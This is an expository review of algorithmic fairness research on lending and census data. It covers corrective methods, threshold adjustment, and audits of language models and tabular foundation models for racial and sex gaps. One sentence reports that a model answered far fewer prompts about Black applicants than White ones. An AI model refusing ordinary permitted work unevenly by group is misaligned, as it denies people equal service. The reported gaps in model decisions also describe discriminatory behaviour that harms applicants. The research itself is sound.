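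Compressing a model with lower-precision settings to make it run faster had larger effects. It changed 5 of the 40 verdicts on whether a gap was within 5 points and 10 of the 24 rankings of model types, but none of the verdicts under the four-fifths rule. Each of those 5 verdicts was already uncertain because the gap's confidence interval included 5 points. For these tabular models, an auditor has more reason to worry about sampling error than about hardware.

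### Corrective methods can make decisions more arbitrary

*Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Long, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) shows that corrective methods can increase disagreement between models while improving group fairness and accuracy. One reason is that there are many ways to close a gap. If a lender needs to approve 50 more people in group B and 200 have scores just below the threshold, it may approve different people depending on the training run.

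*Different Horses for Different Courses* (Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) measures this disagreement as *ambiguity*, the share of people who receive different predictions from at least two models of similar accuracy. Ambiguity is stricter than self-consistency. If one of 101 models gives a person a different prediction from the other 100, that person counts as ambiguous, even though their self-consistency is 0.98.

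The table compares a plain neural network with three corrective methods. The gap penalty discourages differences in average predictions between groups. Prejudice remover penalizes any statistical link between predictions and group. Adversarial debiasing trains a second network to guess a person's group and penalizes the first network when the guesses are right.

| Dataset | Plain model | Gap penalty | Prejudice remover | Adversarial debiasing |
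|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 17% | 30% | 34% | 47% |
| German Credit | 55% | 57% | 60% | 87% |
| ACSIncome | 26% | 35% | 75% | 49% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | 27% | 33% | 32% | 69% |

Adversarial debiasing produced high ambiguity on nearly every dataset, while the ambiguity from prejudice remover varied widely. Some of the increase may come from combining runs that applied a correction at different strengths, since the plain model has no strength setting.

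Equally accurate models don't always disagree severely. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) finds that such models agreed about individual inmates far more often than in the theoretical worst case. It recommends giving each inmate the lowest risk score from any of the models. A lender using the equivalent rule would approve everyone whom at least one model approves, which would avoid arbitrary refusals but probably lead to more defaults.

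### No method leads consistently

Simson and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of corrective methods, based on 5,440 models they trained on FairGround, their collection of 44 datasets. They compare seven methods, of which two change the data, four change the training, and one sets a separate threshold for each group.

No method consistently outperformed the others. Learning fair representations (LFR), adversarial debiasing and a method that searches over differently weighted models often ranked well, but their rankings varied considerably between datasets. LFR sometimes failed to produce a usable model, and adversarial debiasing often reduced accuracy sharply.

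Many corrections changed a fairness or accuracy score by no more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Simson and colleagues interpret these cases as failures of the method, but some of the datasets may have had almost no gap to correct.

The researchers then tried to use the dataset's properties to predict how well each method would work. One property, how well the other columns predict the protected attribute, mattered for all seven methods when predicting changes in the equalized odds difference. For instance, if occupation and working hours reveal a person's sex, a model can treat men and women differently without using the sex column. Differences in base rates mattered a lot for some methods and hardly at all for others.

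These importance scores don't show whether a property helps or hurts a method. Many of the 136 combinations of dataset and protected attribute share records, so they provide less evidence than 136 separate datasets would. Simson and colleagues describe the results as illustrative rather than as a definitive benchmark.

Chance can also reorder methods. If a gap has a standard deviation of s between runs, and two methods have m independent runs each, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their average gaps is about

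1.96 × s × √(2/m).

The table applies this to the demographic parity differences that Han and colleagues measured for a plain neural network, assuming that corrected models vary as much as the plain one.

| Dataset and attribute | Standard deviation | Margin, one run each | Margin, ten runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, age | 6.0 points | 16.7 | 5.3 |
| Bank Marketing, age | 4.3 points | 11.8 | 3.7 |
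| Adult, sex | 0.7 points | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| ACSIncome (California), sex | 0.3 points | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Bank Marketing has 41,188 records, but the gap between its age groups is unstable because only about one client in 39 belongs to the smaller group. With five runs, as in FairGround, the margin for German Credit would be about 7.5 points. Testing both methods on the same splits usually reduces these margins.

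### Tuning can change the winner

Training settings can change a ranking as much as the dataset can. Han and colleagues ran 45,079 experiments and concluded that HSIC, a penalty on the statistical link between predictions and group, best balanced fairness and accuracy. They used one standard set of training settings and combined the results across datasets.

Ganesh and colleagues reused their code but tried seven combinations of batch size, learning rate and network size on each dataset. On Adult, prejudice remover and a gap penalty did as well as or better than HSIC under some settings. With large batches and a high learning rate, most of the methods that had done well failed to train properly, but adversarial debiasing gave good results.

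HSIC also did not clearly outperform the other methods on German Credit or COMPAS. It estimates the link between predictions and group membership by comparing pairs of people within a training batch, and training on these small datasets uses small batches. Combining results across mostly large datasets had hidden this weakness.

After tuning, several methods performed about equally well on almost every dataset, and on German Credit all seven did. But the comparison uses each method's best results across settings and random seeds, which favors methods that had lucky runs. On a dataset as small as German Credit, almost any method could look competitive after enough attempts. A fairer test would choose the settings on one set of records and report the results on another.

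When methods perform similarly, a developer can choose by training time or stability. On ACSIncome, training with the gap penalty took about as long as training the plain model, 7 minutes and 10 seconds, while training with prejudice remover took 10 minutes.

### Adjusting the thresholds of a strong model

Ding and colleagues conjectured that no corrective method beats threshold adjustment on their census tasks, for either selection rates or error rates. This assumes that the adjustment starts from the best available unconstrained model. They believed that well-tuned tree models were already close to the best accuracy possible with the recorded columns, and earlier theory shows that adjusting the thresholds of such a model is close to optimal.

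In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt tested the conjecture for error rates and identified two problems with earlier comparisons. Researchers often applied threshold adjustment to a weaker model than the rival method used. They also required threshold adjustment to remove the gap completely, while allowing the rival method to leave some of it.

Suppose threshold adjustment gives model A an accuracy of 78% and no gap, while a rival method gives model B 79% and a gap of 5 points. Neither result is clearly better. *Unprocessing* makes them comparable by setting each group's threshold to maximize accuracy, ignoring the gap. If A reaches 81% and B 80%, A's scores are more useful for prediction. Adjusting A's thresholds to allow a 5-point gap may well beat B's original 79%.

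Allowing error rates to differ by a few percentage points between groups can reduce or remove the need to make worse decisions about one group. Suppose that when 20% of non-payers in each group get loans, a model can approve 80% of good payers in group A but only 70% in group B. To equalize both error rates at that level, the lender would have to make worse decisions about group A, for example by refusing some people at random.

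Cruz and Hardt trained 1,000 models on each of the five Folktables tasks, using four ordinary types of model, five corrective methods and varied training settings. Their main experiments compare the four largest racial groups in the data. For each task, they unprocessed all the models, chose the most accurate one on a validation set, and adjusted its thresholds to allow gaps of different sizes. On separate test data, this model matched or beat all 1,000 original models at every size of gap, within the margin of error. Experiments with two racial groups and with a medical survey gave the same result and brought the total to 11,000 models.

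The starting gap depended heavily on which groups were compared. The most accurate model for ACSIncome had an equalized odds difference of 38 points across four racial groups, but 16 points between White and Black people alone.

Despite this result, other corrective methods may still be useful. On three of the five tasks, the most accurate model after unprocessing had been trained with one. Its advantage came from better scores, perhaps because some corrective methods use far more computation. FairGround doesn't contradict the result, because it applied threshold adjustment only to logistic regression.

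The evidence is strong for equalizing error rates on large census datasets. Cruz and Hardt didn't test mortgage data or demographic parity, which the original conjecture also covered. US law may also forbid lenders from setting separate thresholds by race.

*On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) tests threshold adjustment and another method that changes a model's decisions after training. Neither was reliable across all the datasets and model types. For example, threshold adjustment worked consistently on a student dataset, but on Adult its reliability depended on the model type.

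Researchers have also started to use language models for this task, changing the instructions and examples in the prompt to reduce gaps. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) finds that conventional corrective methods consistently do better than these techniques on real tabular datasets.

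## Language models and tabular foundation models tested on the same records

Most of the models in earlier sections learn from one part of a dataset and make predictions about the rest. Two newer kinds of model can skip that training. A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, reads a person's record as text and answers a question about it. A tabular foundation model has already learned from many other tables how columns relate to labels, so it needs only some example rows from the new table. Both use patterns learned from other data, so a gap between groups in their predictions may not come from the dataset at all.

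### From a table row to a prediction

To show a row to a language model, researchers write out each column name with its value. The Adult prompt in *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML* (Liu, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) starts with the task and the two permitted answers, followed by lines such as "age: 24" and "occupation: Sales". A prompt can also include other rows with their labels as examples. Some auditors restrict the reply. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) block every output except A (approve) and B (deny), then take the one to which the model assigns the higher probability.

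Developers train a tabular foundation model on a huge number of tables, often artificial ones. They hide some of the labels in each table and adjust the model until it predicts them well. A lender using such a model on German Credit might supply 800 loans with known outcomes and 200 without. The model compares the rows and predicts all 200 outcomes in one pass. Nothing in the model changes, so the lender has no training step where it could add a fairness constraint.

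### Two ways to audit the same model

An auditor can compare a language model's decisions across real groups, as in earlier sections, or use a *paired test*. In a paired test, the auditor writes two versions of each application that differ only in a signal of the applicant's group, such as the word "Black" or "white".

Suppose a model ignores race and approves everyone with a credit score above 700. A paired test finds no gap, but if 60% of White applicants and 40% of Black applicants have such scores, a comparison of real groups finds a gap of 20 percentage points in approval rates.

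Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, used both designs to test OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. To compare real groups, they matched 2022 HMDA records to Freddie Mac data and asked the model to suggest interest rates for 1,000 loans. When the prompt left out race, the suggested rates were 0.30 percentage points higher for Black borrowers. Adjusting for credit risk reduced the gap to 0.055 points, which was not statistically significant. A paired test, which changes only the borrower's stated race, could not have detected this gap because the prompt did not mention race.

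Stating each borrower's race in the prompt raised the unadjusted gap from 0.30 to 0.68 points. This 0.38-point increase is close to the 0.35 points measured for the same model in a paired test on other applications.

### Mortgage prompts that state the applicant's race

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) first reported the paired test in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*. They took 1,000 real HMDA applications and made six versions of each, one for every combination of two races and three invented credit scores. They gave the models details of the loan, the property, and the applicant's finances and race, then asked for a decision and an interest rate. The paper covers models available in April 2024, so its numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

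GPT-4 Turbo approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical White applicants, about the same effect as lowering a White applicant's credit score by 120 points. For applicants with a credit score of about 654, the gap was 13.3 percentage points.

All eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants, but their approval gaps varied. The smaller of Meta's two models approved everyone, so no gap could appear. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus answered only 74% of the prompts about Black applicants but nearly all of those about White applicants. Dropping unanswered prompts from an audit would hide this difference.

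Adding the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" eliminated GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap and cut its interest rate gap from 0.35 points to 0.14. A reminder to comply with fair-lending law removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest rate gap.

The direction of the gap can depend on which outcome an auditor chooses. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (Cook and Kazinnik, 2025) used a much shorter prompt, in which a Black or white man with a given credit score walks into a bank. At low scores, a small Mistral model suggested higher interest rates for the Black man than for the white man, but its confidence that he should get the loan was also higher.

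### Names and neighborhoods as signals

A lender is unlikely to put race in a prompt, so auditors also test indirect signals. When Bowen and colleagues replaced the stated race with names that most people associate with Black or White Americans, GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap fell to 1.3 points. When they instead used cities with high or low Black populations, the approval gap was no longer statistically significant, though a small gap in interest rates remained.

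Tripathy and Buckmann found no gap in approvals between White and Black names in a newer model, Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters. The model approved 27.27% of 1,500 invented applicants when they had White names and 27.13% when the same applicants had Black names. The decisions differed in 22 pairs, with 12 favoring the White name and 10 the Black name. Because the applicants in each pair differ only in name, the margin of error on the gap is about 0.6 points, compared with about 3.2 points for two separate groups of 1,500 people.

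*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, November 2026) found much larger gaps when the neighborhood changed. The researchers took 2023 home-purchase loan applications from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They paired each application with a version that had the minority share and relative income of a mostly White area in the same metropolitan region. The two areas' relative incomes could differ slightly, so minority share wasn't quite the only difference within a pair. This gave 8,373 pairs from five states.

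They tested four small open models with four prompts each. The table shows how many percentage points higher each model's denial rate was for the version from the minority area, averaged over 15 combinations of state and group.

| Model | No fairness instruction | Told to act as a fair-lending examiner | Told to ignore the neighborhood | Told to follow credit law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 14.1 | 5.6 | 10.3 |
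| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 9.7 | 8.2 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

No instruction helped every model, and the examiner role widened the gap for three of them. By contrast, "use no bias" worked on GPT-4 Turbo, but the models and signals differ. Agarwal and colleagues used a prompt format that most of these models weren't trained on, which may have made the instructions less effective.

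The gaps are probably larger than they would be across all mortgage applicants. Real lenders had denied every application in the sample, and GPT-4 Turbo's racial gaps were largest for risky loans. The prompts also left out credit scores, so the models may have relied more on the neighborhood.

Llama-3.1-8B showed a 12-point gap here but none in Tripathy and Buckmann's name-based test, where the prompts included a credit score. The missing scores here might also help explain the difference, but the prompts differ in too many other ways to be sure.

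### Gaps in the reasons for denial

The models also had to choose from nine standard reasons for a denial. Agarwal and colleagues compared these reasons in pairs where the model denied both versions. Llama-3.1-8B cited collateral more often for the minority area in 13 of the 15 combinations, although the loan-to-value ratio was the same in both versions. The finance model often cited credit history more for the minority area, although the prompt contained no information about it.

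Mistral-7B denied both versions almost equally often, so it would pass an audit of its decisions alone. But for Hispanic areas in New York, it gave "Other" as a reason in 51.3% of denials, compared with 7.7% for the matched White areas. Those percentages come from only about 78 pairs, but the same pattern was significant in 11 of the 15 combinations. Applicants can't correct or dispute "Other", and US credit rules require lenders to state specific reasons.

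Fairness instructions made this problem more common. When the prompt told the four models to follow credit law, the number of combinations with significantly more "Other" for the minority area rose from 20 to 35 out of 60.

### How the signal defines the group

Each signal tests the treatment of different people.

| Signal | Whom the test treats as Black | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Stated race | Anyone the prompt calls Black | People whose race the lender doesn't state |
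| Name | People with distinctively Black names | Black people with other names |
| Neighborhood | Everyone in a majority-Black area | Black people who live elsewhere |

In Agarwal and colleagues' study, up to half the residents of a majority-Black area can be non-Black, and an "Asian" area needs to be only 30% Asian. An area's label may therefore not match a resident's race. A similar mismatch arises when auditors infer race from surnames and addresses.

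A neighborhood gap therefore differs in size from a racial gap. Suppose a model denies people in minority areas 12 percentage points more often, whatever their race, and 60% of Black applicants and 10% of White applicants live in such areas. The neighborhood effect would add 12 × (0.6 − 0.1), or 6 percentage points, to the Black–White gap in denials.

### Language models on Adult and German Credit

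Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from the early ChatGPT period, by comparing real groups rather than paired versions. Given no examples, the model predicted an income above $50,000 for 6.5% of the women in Adult and 46.4% of the men. About 11% of women and 30% of men in the dataset earn that much, so the model exaggerated the difference.

| GPT-3.5 on Adult | Demographic parity difference, in points | Equal opportunity difference, in points |
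|---|---|---|
| No examples | 39.9 | 48.3 |
| No examples, sex left out | 28.7 | 27.3 |
| 50 solved examples | 25.7 | 27.1 |
| Further training on Adult | 19.0 | 7.1 |

Leaving sex out of the prompt didn't hide it from GPT-3.5, because the prompt still included a relationship column with values such as "husband" and "wife". Solved examples reduced the gaps, and further training reduced them more, bringing the equal opportunity difference below the 12.3 points of an ordinary neural network. This suggests that much of the original gap came from what GPT-3.5 had learned elsewhere.

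On German Credit, GPT-3.5 showed almost no gap between the two groups because it classified about 98% of borrowers as good risks. Its accuracy was close to 50%. The groups also came from the miscoded field for sex and marital status, so the result is not useful evidence of how the model treats women.

### Whether the models had seen the data

Adult and German Credit have been public since the 1990s, so a language model's training text may include their records and labels, in which case an audit would partly measure memorization. Liu and colleagues didn't test for this, but their results show little sign that GPT-3.5 had memorized individual labels. Its accuracy on German Credit was too low for that. On Adult, its predictions were right for 89.8% of women, barely above the roughly 89% it would have reached by predicting a low income for every woman. It could still have learned general facts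 about the dataset, such as that most of its high earners are men.

For the mortgage tests, Bowen and colleagues chose 2022 applications to avoid records in the models' training data. This may not have worked for every model, since the government released the 2022 file in 2023 and some of the models came out in 2024. Memorization matters less in a paired test, however, because a model that had memorized the lender's decision would tend to repeat it for both versions of the application, which would shrink the gap between them.

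### Training a tabular foundation model for fairness

*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (August 2026) builds fairness into the model during training. The training data are 300,000 small artificial tables, so the model can't have seen the benchmark records. In each table, a randomly chosen column serves as the protected attribute. One part of the model predicts the label and another predicts the protected attribute. Training adjusts the part they share to make the protected attribute harder to predict, which discourages the model from using proxies for it. A single setting controls the strength of this correction.

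A bank would mark sex as the protected attribute in its example rows, so it would need to know the sex of the people in those rows, but not of new applicants. US lenders outside the mortgage market often don't know their applicants' sex.

The paper tests the model on 120 ACS tasks, one for each combination of the five Folktables labels, eight states and three attributes (sex, age split at 25, and race limited to Black and White people). Another 12 tasks come from six other datasets, including Adult, German Credit, COMPAS and labeled photographs of celebrities. TabPFNv2.5 is a leading tabular foundation model without a fairness correction. All figures are averages, and the gaps are in percentage points.

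| Tasks | Model | Accuracy | Demographic parity difference | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 ACS tasks | TabPFNv2.5 | 77.0% | 12.1 | 14.5 |
| | XGBoost | 74.4% | 11.6 | 14.4 |
| | Fair model, mild correction | 72.9% | 7.7 | 9.8 |
| | Fair model, strong correction | 68.8% | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| 12 other tasks | TabPFNv2.5 | 79.3% | 9.7 | 10.6 |
| | XGBoost | 78.0% | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| | Fair model, mild correction | 75.2% | 4.9 | 5.6 |
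| | Fair model, strong correction | 70.8% | 1.1 | 1.5 |

Without a correction, TabPFNv2.5 had about the same gaps between groups as XGBoost, which learns only from the dataset. The gaps in tabular foundation models therefore seem to come mostly from the example rows.

The accuracy losses on the ACS tasks are larger than they look, because always predicting the more common label would be right about 64% of the time, averaging the national figures for the five tasks. TabPFNv2.5 beats that by 13 points, while the strongly corrected model beats it by only 5. Some of the loss comes from the fair model's much smaller network rather than from the correction. In a check on ten tasks, the same small network without the correction was about as accurate as the mildly corrected one but had larger gaps between groups.

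The near-zero gaps on the 12 other tasks need checking. The paper reports an average demographic parity difference of 1.1 points for the strong correction, with a standard deviation of 10. Twelve tasks with three runs each give 36 gaps, none of which can be negative under the paper's definition, and 36 such values averaging 1.1 can't have a standard deviation above about 7. The figure may be a misprint, or the researchers may have averaged signed gaps that cancel out.

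The fair model didn't perform best in every test. For age groups on ACSIncome in Alabama, exponentiated gradient balanced accuracy and equalized odds better. But exponentiated gradient needs retraining for every dataset and fairness target. Testing it on the 12 other tasks took 1,188 training runs, while one fair model handled all 12.

The paper doesn't compare the fair model with a version of TabPFNv2.5 whose thresholds are adjusted for each group. Cruz and Hardt's results on the same ACS tasks suggest that this version would be a strong competitor for equalizing error rates, but using it would require knowing each new applicant's group.
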